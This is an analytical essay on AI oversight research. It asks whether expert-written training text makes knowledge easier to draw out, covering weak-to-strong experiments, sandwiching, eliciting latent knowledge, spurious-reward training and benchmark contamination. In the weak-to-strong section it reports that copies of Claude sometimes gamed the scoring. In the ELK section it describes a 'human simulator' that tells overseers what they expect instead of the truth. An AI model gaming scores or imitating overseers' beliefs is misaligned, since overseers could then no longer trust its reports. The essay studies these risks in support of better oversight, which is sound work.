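Suppose three specialists answer four-option questions, always correctly in their own field and by guessing in the other two. Each averages (100 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 50%. Within any one field, half of their combined answers are correct and each wrong option gets a sixth, so a model that chooses the most common answer is always right. If the two outsiders believe the same myth instead of guessing, the myth gets two thirds of the answers and the truth one third, so the model repeats the myth. The model would then give the correct answer only if the specialist wrote more about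 the field than the two outsiders combined.

In this example, at least one of the three experts knew and wrote each correct answer, although none of them could have supplied them all. The chess model, by contrast, played better than any of the players it learned from.

### Tracing answers to training documents

If a developer publishes a model's training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, researchers can search it for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that traces a model's output through trillions of tokens of training text. The tool finds the longest passages in the output that also occur word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them by relevance. Its index is sorted like a dictionary, so each comparison halves the text left to search, and about forty comparisons can search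 a trillion tokens.

This method can find the leaflet a sentence was copied from, but it fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. The method did well on seven-token snippets, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top. A model that writes "anti-inflammatory painkillers" where the leaflet has "ibuprofen" would break the match in the same way.

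Tracing finds little copying on questions that call for judgement. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the OLMoTrace method to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Few of the words matched training text exactly. Of those that did, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The model may have borrowed phrases while reaching its own judgement, but a decision can be a single word, so it would contribute few copied words even if the model had taken it from an ethics textbook.

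When a model states a fact, researchers can look for the training examples that caused it to do so, as well as for matching words. *TRAK* (2023) describes this as fact tracing. One benchmark for it fine-tunes a pretrained model on a set of abstracts, then selects the questions that the model answers correctly only after fine-tuning. The abstracts evidently caused the improvement on these questions, and a tracing method has to identify which abstracts were responsible.

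This is harder for pretraining, where the same fact may appear in thousands of documents. Deleting any single leaflet about warfarin would change almost nothing, because the model would still learn the same fact from the others. A search for a single document that caused the answer would find none, even if the answer depended entirely on the leaflets as a group.

### A definition based on removal

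A better test is to consider the documents together: **knowledge counts as retrieved to the degree that removing the relevant expert text would remove it.** In principle, researchers could train two models that differ only in this text, with the same amount of unrelated writing in its place for the second model. Experts would then supervise both, so that each showed what it could do. The result can be expressed as a fraction:

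degree retrieved = (score with expert text − score without it) / (score with expert text − score from guessing)

For example, suppose a model scores 85% on four-option medical questions, and an otherwise identical model trained without the expert text scores 40%. Guessing would score 25%, so the degree retrieved is (85 − 40) / (85 − 25) = 45 / 60, or 0.75. The remaining quarter of the above-chance score came from other sources, such as lay writing or general reasoning. This fraction measures how far the argument's first premise holds for a given model and task, but not how much harder the second model would be for laypeople to oversee.

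The definition settles the cases that the two questions could not. A chess program that learned only from its own games scores 0, even if its openings also appear in a book, because removing the book would not change how it plays. The side-effects calculation also scores 0 if the model learned it entirely from patients' accounts of their own symptoms.

For other cases, the result depends on which text the researchers remove. Zhang and colleagues left out the games of every player rated above 1000, and their model still reached about 1450. It therefore did not retrieve its skill from the games of players at that level, but the skill would disappear if the researchers removed all human games. No document states the conclusion about the heart drug, so a filter for documents that state it would remove nothing, but removing the two papers behind it would probably prevent the model from reaching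 it.

Removing enough text from a language model's training data makes almost anything it does look like retrieval. A model that proves new theorems would probably prove nothing if it had been trained without any mathematical writing, but it would be odd to say that it had retrieved the theorems. Researchers should therefore report two figures, one for removing the text that states or explains the answer and another for removing all expert text on the subject. The difference between them indicates how much the model worked out from what experts had written.

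The researchers also need to choose which text to remove by its content, not its author. Many patients repeat online what a doctor or leaflet told them. If the researchers removed only documents written by doctors, the model could learn the same advice from the patients, and the fraction would be too low. They should remove a post that passes on the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, but keep one in which a patient describes feeling dizzy after a new tablet.

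## Whether knowledge that people wrote down is easier to draw out

Two models could know the same amount about warfarin and score equally well when supervised by a doctor, while a layperson could get reliable advice from only one of them. If premise 2 is true, we should expect that one to be the model that learned from doctors' writing.

Most of the evidence comes from weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small model takes the layperson's place. Researchers can repeat these experiments on many tasks and compare how much of the strong model's ability the small model draws out.

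### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that had not yet been fine-tuned. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest, but all learned from the same data. The models worked on three kinds of task.

- The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as science, ethics and common sense. The researchers turned every item into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, so guessing scores 50%.
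- The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. The model reads the moves of a game as text and has to supply the best next move.
- In reward modelling, the model sees two replies to the same ChatGPT user and predicts which one a human rater preferred. Companies use such predictions to train their assistants.

On the language tasks, the small model learned from half of the training questions, then estimated the probability that the proposed answer to each question in the other half was correct. The large model, called the student, trained on these probabilities as its weak labels.

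The table gives the share of the performance gap that the students recovered.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | With improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Higher, especially for large students, when models of intermediate size passed the labels up in steps |
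| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | About 30% to 40%, but only by using the correct labels to decide when to stop training |

The improvement on the language tasks came from training the student partly on its own answers. The target for each question was a weighted average of the supervisor's estimate and the student's own yes or no, with the student's answer given a weight of up to three quarters. If the supervisor gives a correct answer only a 30% chance of being right and the student answers yes, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training reinforces the student's answer over the supervisor's. This helps only if the student's answers, which come from pretraining, are mostly right to begin with. The method also relied on the researchers' knowledge that half of the proposed answers were correct, which overseers of a real system would usually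 lack.

### Whether leakage explains the order

The three tasks fall in the order we would expect from pretraining leakage. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in their test, at least in some form. The data also contained chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, but those players did not always choose the best move. The reward-modelling comparisons came from OpenAI's private data, so the pretraining data probably did not include the raters' verdicts, although it did include plenty of advice on how to write a helpful answer.

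But the tasks also differ in other ways that could produce the same order. A poor supervisor still gets more than half of yes-or-no labels right, whereas a poor chess player may suggest the wrong move nearly every time. In reward modelling, scores ranged only from about 60% to 72%, so recovering a tenth of the gap means gaining about one percentage point. The raters' preferences are also inconsistent.

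The share recovered also depends on which questions are mislabeled. In a further test, it varied widely when the researchers made several sets of labels with the same number of errors but placed them differently, for example on random questions or on the longest ones. A student can average out random errors, but it can easily learn a rule such as "long questions get the wrong label".

Leakage also doesn't explain how the results changed with the student's size. All the students had the same pretraining data, yet larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks and a smaller share on chess. Some of the large chess students did worse after training on labels from a much weaker model than with no fine-tuning.

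The low figure for reward modelling may partly reflect a poor method. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a test on a chat dataset with two of Alibaba's small Qwen models. Two human researchers spent a week on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working as researchers, raised this to 97% after five more days, with the same student and so the same pretraining. This is weak evidence about elicitation in general, since Anthropic found that the copies sometimes gamed the scoring, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain vanished in production. Still, it shows that the share of the gap recovered can change greatly while the student's knowledge stays the same.

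A student may also improve by learning things from its supervisor that it didn't already know. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) separates this effect from elicitation, in which weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. On the training questions, the supervisor's extra knowledge contributed at least as much as elicitation. A high share recovered therefore doesn't always mean that the student's own knowledge was easy to draw out.

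Lang, Huang and Li (2026) provide a better-controlled comparison in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used the same student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, on three datasets where the supervisor and the ceiling had similar scores. SciQ tests the kind of facts found in science textbooks. CosmosQA tests judgments about what is likely to be true in a short everyday story, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about an accompanying passage.

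| Dataset | GPT-2 supervisor, % correct | Student after plain fine-tuning | Ceiling | Gap recovered | Gap recovered with a better supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 46% | 45% |
| CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 89.7 | 21% | 21% |
| BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 89.9 | 4% | 18% |

The textbook facts were the easiest to draw out, as premise 2 predicts. However, recalling a fact and reading a passage are different abilities, so the comparison varies both the task and the source of the knowledge. The last column, where a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced GPT-2, also shows that BoolQ's result depended heavily on the supervisor.

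One experiment in the original study comes closer to varying only the text. Before the reward-modelling test, Burns and colleagues trained some student models further to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without indicating which replies the raters had preferred. The share of the gap recovered rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same training. Training on relevant text thus made the ability easier to draw out, beyond any improvement in the ability itself. This is the study's most direct support for premise 2, but the text consisted of conversations on every subject, not expert writing. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have leaked information about what a good reply looks like.

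### Why leakage may favour prompting

Burns and colleagues expect some abilities of future systems to be "latent", meaning that no one demonstrates them in the training data. A system might acquire such an ability by predicting raw data, or by trial and error with rewards. The researchers think latent abilities may be harder to elicit. This is close to premise 2, but they offer it as an intuition and do not measure the difference.

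Burns and colleagues also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. On seven of the language tasks, they compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing five solved examples. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. They suggest that a prompt works especially well when it resembles text likely to appear in the model's training data, such as a page of exam questions. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it may depend less on this resemblance.

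They did not test the conjecture, but it matters for sandwiching because the participants in the 2022 experiment could only talk to the model, not fine-tune it. If the conjecture is right, expert text inflated the participants' results more than it inflated the fine-tuning results in the tables above.

### When the student copies the overseer

Training on human writing may also make knowledge harder to draw out. A model trained this way becomes good at predicting what people will say, including what they will get wrong. If laypeople then label its training examples, it may learn to give the answers a layperson would give. Burns and colleagues think their experiments understate this danger, because the small models supervised large models that had learned to predict people's writing but not small models' mistakes. In those experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors'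 errors than smaller student models did.

To test the effect of easy copying, the researchers added a sentence to every question, giving the supervisor's opinion and asking for the student's. The student could then match its training labels by repeating that opinion. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the method that lets students overrule their supervisors. The students still had all the knowledge from pretraining, but the training no longer brought it out.

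Both worries mean that current results may be too good, one because expert writing about warfarin makes the right answer easier to find, and the other because lay writing about it makes the layperson's wrong answer easier to find. A future system that has read millions of posts by patients might discover a drug interaction that no expert has described. It would have no written answer to draw on, but it would still be very good at predicting what its overseers expect to hear.

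A system trained only on measurements would be less able to predict its overseers' mistakes, which could make it easier to supervise in this respect. Whether premise 2 holds may therefore depend on what replaces the expert text. A model trained on hospital records and patients' forums might be harder to oversee than one trained on the records alone.

### The test on images

Burns and colleagues also ran an experiment without pretraining leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without labels such as "dog" or "teapot" and without any text from which to learn them.

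AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained a linear probe on top of each one. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers for each category and chooses the category with the highest sum. It can succeed only if the model already represents the categories fairly directly. The researchers tested the probes on 10,000 other images.

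| Student | AlexNet, % correct | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5% |

Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that the model did not get from any text or label. The shares recovered are also similar to many of those from plain fine-tuning on language tasks, so leakage is not needed to reach that level. This counts against any version of premise 2 in which unwritten knowledge is nearly impossible to draw out.

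Premise 2, however, makes the weaker claim that knowledge people didn't write down is harder to draw out. Testing it would require another, equally able image model that had learned from labels or captions, and the experiment didn't include one. The better of the two students also recovered the smaller share, leaving more than ten points of its ability unused.

People also already had this knowledge, even though the model wasn't given it in writing. Anyone can see that a photograph shows a teapot, and people chose the 1,000 categories because they already had names for them. Photographers tend to put the object they care about in the middle of the picture, so even unlabelled photographs reflect human interests. A pattern in chest scans that predicts illness but that no radiologist has noticed would be a better example of knowledge that experts lack.

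Finally, DINO models can't answer questions, so AlexNet had to supply 40,000 labels to draw out what they knew. A participant in a sandwiching experiment usually has a conversation with the model instead. The image test shows that training on weak labels can work without leakage, but it doesn't test whether questioning can.

### A model that imitates the experts

When experts score a model's answers, they cannot distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that predicts what an expert would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the underlying problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is going on. People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell whether the diamond is safe.

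Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor knows about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers are identical in the simple cases, so the training does not favor the translator. But if a thief tampers with the camera so cleverly that no viewer could notice, the translator reports the theft and the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten applies the same argument to language models. If the people who grade the answers never make a mistake, training rewards a model equally for telling the truth and for telling them what they believe.

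In a sandwiching experiment on medicine, the model could imitate either laypeople or doctors. If it tells laypeople what laypeople believe, the experts will mark many of its answers wrong, which will expose the imitation. If it tells them what doctors believe, it will get nearly full marks. For example, it will warn that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding, as a truthful model would. The imitator and the truthful model would differ if they had found a dangerous interaction in patient records that no doctor knows about. The truthful model would report it, while the imitator would answer that there is no known interaction, and the experts would agree with the imitator.

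Expert text makes this imitation easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, because a human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, while a translator may need only a way to match the predictor's concepts to ours. But a language model pretrained on expert writing already has a good model of how experts think, because it was trained to predict what they write next, so imitating them adds very little complexity. No text, though, shows how to describe something that no expert knows. If existing language models think partly in ways unlike ours, Christiano and colleagues expect it to become increasingly unclear whether their words express their own beliefs or predict ours.

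Errors in the experts' answers make the problem worse. When the answer key contains these errors, a model that imitates the experts scores higher than a truthful one by repeating them.

One reply is to train on cases in which someone knows more than the person judging. In the diamond example, a person could secretly tamper with the camera and supply the correct answer. In medicine, researchers could use cases in which a later operation revealed what the doctors had missed. This rules out a model that imitates a doctor making a quick judgement, but the model could still imitate an ideal doctor who considers every possibility known to medicine. AI assistants could widen the range of cases people can judge by helping them discover more. Christiano and colleagues object that training a system to predict well may uncover facts more efficiently than any process that also explains them to people.

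They see more promise in penalising computation, because the truthful reporter can look up a conclusion the predictor has already reached, whereas the imitator has to work out separately what a person would conclude. The penalty fails if the person's reasoning is easy to simulate, or if translating from a very large predictor takes a lot of computation.

*ELK contest submission*, an entry in a competition that followed the 2021 report, proposes instead that the system make its predictions from the reporter's answers alone. A reporter that leaves out whatever people don't know would then spoil the predictions, so training should favour one that includes it. Other proposals reward answers that are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample, in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose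 among stories a person would find plausible.

Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe any plausible way for it to fail. They show that a model could pass every expert test by imitation, but not that current models do.

A chess experiment hints at what happens when people can score only the easier questions. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct solutions to easy puzzles, then tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. The models improved on the full range of puzzles, but on the hard ones they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Training on questions that weak players could mark did not draw out more of what the models knew about the hard ones. This doesn't show that the models were imitating weak players, as they may instead have learned which moves tend to solve easy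 puzzles.

### What the mathematics assumes about pretraining

Several recent papers prove conditions under which a student can learn well from a weak supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a simplified task in which each input is a list of *d* random numbers and the correct answer depends on one weighted sum of them. Learning the task means finding the right weights, which we can picture as a direction in *d*-dimensional space.

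The inputs in the unlabelled data vary more along one direction than along any other. Pretraining finds this direction with the statistical method principal component analysis. The match between this direction and the one the task needs ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction. For sufficiently hard tasks, and with a number of examples proportional to *d*, it then learns almost nothing even from correct labels. With pretraining that starts it close enough to the right direction, labels from a weak supervisor keep pulling it closer. Apart from a term that vanishes as *d* grows, its expected error after training is at most

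w × D₀ + (1 − w) × D∞

Here D₀ is the largest starting error the proof allows, and D∞ is a floor that rises with the supervisor's systematic bias. The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks as training continues, so the bound moves from D₀ towards D∞. In Yao and colleagues' worked examples, the proof requires a start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, although in simulations the method worked from as far as about 50 degrees.

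They also tested real language models at 471 stages of pretraining, 154 for a Pythia model and 317 for an OLMo model, on predicting which replies people find helpful or harmless. Early in pretraining, the students failed to beat their weak supervisors. Later they succeeded, and then their performance levelled off. Students tended to do better when a linear probe could read the right answer more accurately from the model's activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation between stages. But by each later stage the models had read more of every kind of text, including expert text, so the test can't show whether expert text in particular made the difference.

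Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has narrowed the student's search to a small region of *s* dimensions that contains the right direction, but has not identified the direction itself. They prove that weak labels can then identify it from a number of examples that grows roughly as *s* to the power 1.5, however large the full dimension *d* is. If *s* is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is elicitation in a precise sense, because the labels only have to select from what the student already represents.

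The proof relies on strong assumptions: the inputs follow a bell curve, the correct answer is a symmetric function of the relevant sum, nearly all the training examples fall within the right region, and the supervisor is already close to the right direction. It also does not guarantee that the student's error will fall below the supervisor's. The result therefore explains how weak labels can draw out a feature quickly, but not why a student would become much more accurate than its supervisor.

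Under other assumptions, the outlook is worse. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treat a strong pretrained model as a mixture of hidden ways of answering, such as the cautious style of a leaflet and the confident style of a forum post. Good supervision should change how often the model uses each one. If the supervisor's labels are biased, training on them leaves an error that no amount of data removes, and having the strong model correct the labels first also leaves an error. An idealised statistical procedure could remove the error, so the necessary information is present, but Somerstep and colleagues don't expect that procedure to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. A strong model may therefore be hard to supervise even when one of its ways of answering gives the right answer.

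A student can also beat its supervisor without any pretrained knowledge. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student starts from random weights. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student's trainable weights start at zero, and stopping training early lets it learn the main pattern in the supervisor's labels while ignoring most of the errors. Neither student had any expertise to draw out, so beating a supervisor does not necessarily show that a student already had the knowledge.

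None of these results depends on the features coming from human text. Yao and colleagues' result requires a good match between what the student learned and what the task requires. Awano and Suzuki's proof requires the student to have found the right region, whether from textbooks or from raw measurements. Premise 2 therefore does not follow from the theory, but the theory does not refute it either, because expert text may be what produces a good match in practice.

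There is some reason to expect that written knowledge is easier to draw out. Doctors write about whether a treatment is safe, which is also what a patient wants to know, so a model that predicts their writing would benefit from representing safety directly. A model trained only to predict blood tests might have all the information needed to judge safety, but spread over many features, where no simple question would draw it out. However, the DINO models learned to represent teapots and dogs quite directly without training on any text. Unwritten knowledge may be easy to draw out only when it concerns distinctions that stand out in the data.

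The theory also leaves out the risk that the student will learn to imitate people. In the models of Yao and colleagues and of Awano and Suzuki, the student has no separate feature for what its overseer would say. A language model trained on human writing probably has a feature for what laypeople would say and another for what experts would say, and weak labels may strengthen either of these instead of the feature for what is true.

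Researchers could test this directly by comparing two equally competent models, only one of which learned from expert text. They would use linear probes to measure how easily right answers can be separated from wrong ones in each model's activations. If premise 2 is true because expert text produces a better match, the probes should be less accurate on the model trained without that text.

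## Testing whether the supervision adds anything

If a model already represents the right answers clearly, very little supervision may be enough to elicit them. An overseer could then get good results without judging anything well, and researchers would credit the method with what the model would have done anyway. They can check for this by comparing the real method with supervision that could not have helped.

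### The overseer who accepts everything

If a model is better than its overseer at a task and has no tendency to mislead, the overseer's best strategy is to ask the model and accept whatever it answers. The experiment then succeeds by the usual measure, even though no oversight takes place.

This strategy scores exactly what the model scores alone, so it closes the following share of the gap:

gap closed by always accepting = (model alone − overseer alone) / (ceiling − overseer alone)

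Suppose laypeople answer 45% of a set of medical questions correctly, the model answers 81% correctly, and the same model reaches 90% when experts supervise it. Overseers who always accept the model's answers close (81 − 45) / (90 − 45) = 0.80 of the gap between laypeople and the expert-supervised model. A team whose overseers reached 83% could report that their method closed 0.84 of the gap, although it added only two percentage points to the model's own score. Measured from the always-accept score, the method closed (83 − 81) / (90 − 81) = 0.22 of the remaining gap.

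The same correction lowers the results of the 2022 experiment. The participants closed 0.40 of the remaining gap on MMLU and 0.37 on QuALITY if we start from the model's best score without an overseer, compared with 0.55 and 0.63 if we start from their own unaided scores.

An overseer who does try to judge the answers can end up below this baseline. Rejecting an answer helps if the answer was wrong and the replacement is right, and hurts if the answer was right and the replacement is wrong. Let m be the model's accuracy, h the share of its wrong answers that the overseer rejects, f the share of its right answers that the overseer rejects, and r the chance that a replacement is right. Judging then beats accepting only if

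(1 − m) × h × r > m × f × (1 − r)

Suppose an overseer rejects half of a model's wrong answers, and half of the overseer's replacement answers are correct. If the model is right 80% of the time, the overseer improves accuracy only by rejecting fewer than one in eight of the model's right answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, the limit is about one in 38. So it is unsurprising that novices in some human studies did worse than the model alone.

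Always accepting the model's answer is a poor strategy when the model misleads its overseer or fails to use its ability. In a debate where one of two models has to argue for the wrong answer, a judge who always believes the first speaker scores 50%. Researchers can also plant errors. If a model would score 90% but is made to answer a random 30% of the questions wrongly, an overseer who accepts everything scores 63%. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the model's own mistakes.

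### Rewards decided by coin tosses

The always-accept baseline suits experiments in which people only talk to the model. If they also train it, the training could improve the model regardless of the feedback they give. To test for this, researchers need to train the model on feedback that carries no information, as several teams have done in mathematics.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the approved answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept this procedure but changed what earned a reward. Its main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

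| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Without that comparison, a researcher who trained a model on a layperson's verdicts and saw a 21-point gain would probably have credited the layperson.

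The effect depended on the model. Rewards based on coin tosses or wrong answers rarely helped Meta's Llama models or the OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Math had learned a useful habit in pretraining that almost any reward could strengthen. Before the reward training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. After training with coin-toss rewards, it wrote code in about 95% of its answers.

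Much of the gain didn't require training. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task scored 19.4 points higher than the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with standard evaluations. They argue that a training method should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training.

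It is less clear how random rewards can strengthen a habit, since good and bad answers receive them equally often. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that stops a training step from pushing a word's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, typically 20%. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a word has a probability of 0.85, so its upper limit is 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can only block decreases. For a word with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. Random rewards would therefore make likely words still more likely.

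Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose a different mechanism, in which random rewards harm an accurate model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Memorised questions and fresh arithmetic

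Qwen2.5-Math may also have been trained on the test problems. Shao and colleagues tested it on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, rewards assigned by coin toss raised the score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

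Wu and colleagues tested directly whether models had memorised the questions. They cut each problem off after 60% of its text, let the model continue, and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. Given the fragment "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a Qwen model completed the original question, which was about 2 to the power of 24, and correctly answered 7, while Llama made up a different question.

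| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % of endings reproduced | Llama3.1-8B, % of endings reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were new, Qwen scored only 2%. A model usually cannot solve a problem without seeing the last two fifths of it, so these results are strong evidence of benchmark contamination. Chen and colleagues add that Alibaba's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from similar problems in the training and validation sets of MATH, the collection behind MATH-500. A low score on this test is weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because the model may have been trained on the same problem in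 different words.

Wu and colleagues then needed problems that no model could have memorised. They wrote a program that combines whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes at random into calculations of one to twenty steps. They trained models on 700 problems and tested them on another 300, using calculations of five steps in one experiment and ten in another.

The correct results often had long decimals, so a model would almost never have earned a reward for an exact answer. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for coming close:

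reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the correct result is 50 and the model answers 50.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.005 = 0.745.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and with inverted rewards, performance collapsed.

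Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains most of the earlier gains from random rewards. The fragment test supports this conclusion well, but the arithmetic test is less decisive because its problems are of a different kind as well as new. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help much with a calculation that has a long decimal answer.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for the memorised answers. They first measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. As Qwen2.5-Math was trained on wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text of the problems and solutions. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2, which had shown no signs of memorisation in the fragment test, both measures rose.

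Yan and colleagues traced much of the effect to three of the model's middle layers. On MATH-500 questions they classed as memorised, the original model scored 78% and the trained one 98%. Restoring part of those layers to its original state lowered the score to 86%, removing 12 of the 20 points gained. On LiveMathBench, the same change made no difference.

The model improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training had tidied up the format of its answers or brought out an ability it already had. Memorisation may therefore account for most of the gain on old tests, but uninformative rewards may bring out more than memorised answers.

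### Gains on newly written problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found much larger gains on problems they generated themselves. They used checkpoints (saved versions) of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, some from pretraining and others from mid-training, a shorter phase that uses selected, higher-quality text.

The experiment used 1,000 arithmetic word problems like those in school textbooks, generated from templates, with 200 kept for testing. Each checkpoint was then trained for 500 steps. Four runs per checkpoint rewarded correct answers, and eight assigned rewards by coin toss.

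| Stage | Checkpoint | Score before, % | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, coin tosses | Best coin-toss run, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Early pretraining | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Receptive | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0 |
| Autodidactic | Early mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5 |

A dormant model barely improves, whether its rewards are correct or assigned by coin toss. A receptive model learns quickly from correct rewards but not from coin-toss rewards. An autodidactic, or self-taught, model can also improve from coin-toss rewards.

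Individual runs varied widely around the averages. Of the eight coin-toss runs in early mid-training, four ended between 59% and 77.5% and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. The effect was also inconsistent at later checkpoints. Across the twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the mean effect of coin tosses ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three. At the last checkpoint, coin tosses lowered the average score, which fits Shao and colleagues' finding that coin tosses did not help the finished OLMo model.

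Mao and colleagues interpret the stages in terms of **reachability**, the highest average score that training can achieve from a given checkpoint within a fixed budget, using only permitted methods and information. Reachability can differ between models that currently perform equally well. Two of the pretraining checkpoints each scored 3.5%. After training on correct rewards, one averaged 5.3% (best run 8.5%) and the other averaged 31.1% (best run 55%).

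Training with rewards set by coin tosses gives a lower bound on what training can achieve without information about which answers are correct. Mao and colleagues prove that these rewards carry no such information by imagining two training runs with the same coin tosses but different answer keys. Nothing in the training depends on the key, so both runs produce the same model.

This guarantee fails if the researchers use the answer key to choose the best run. Choosing one run out of eight can add as many as three bits of information about the correct answers, and even one bit is enough to choose a very good model over a very bad one. The mean across runs is therefore the fair measure of what coin tosses achieve.

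Another experiment tested whether the later checkpoint improved more only because its initial answers were better. The researchers saved answers from the last pretraining checkpoint and the early mid-training one, then trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same coin tosses. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Score before, % | Mean gain | Best final score, % |
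|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

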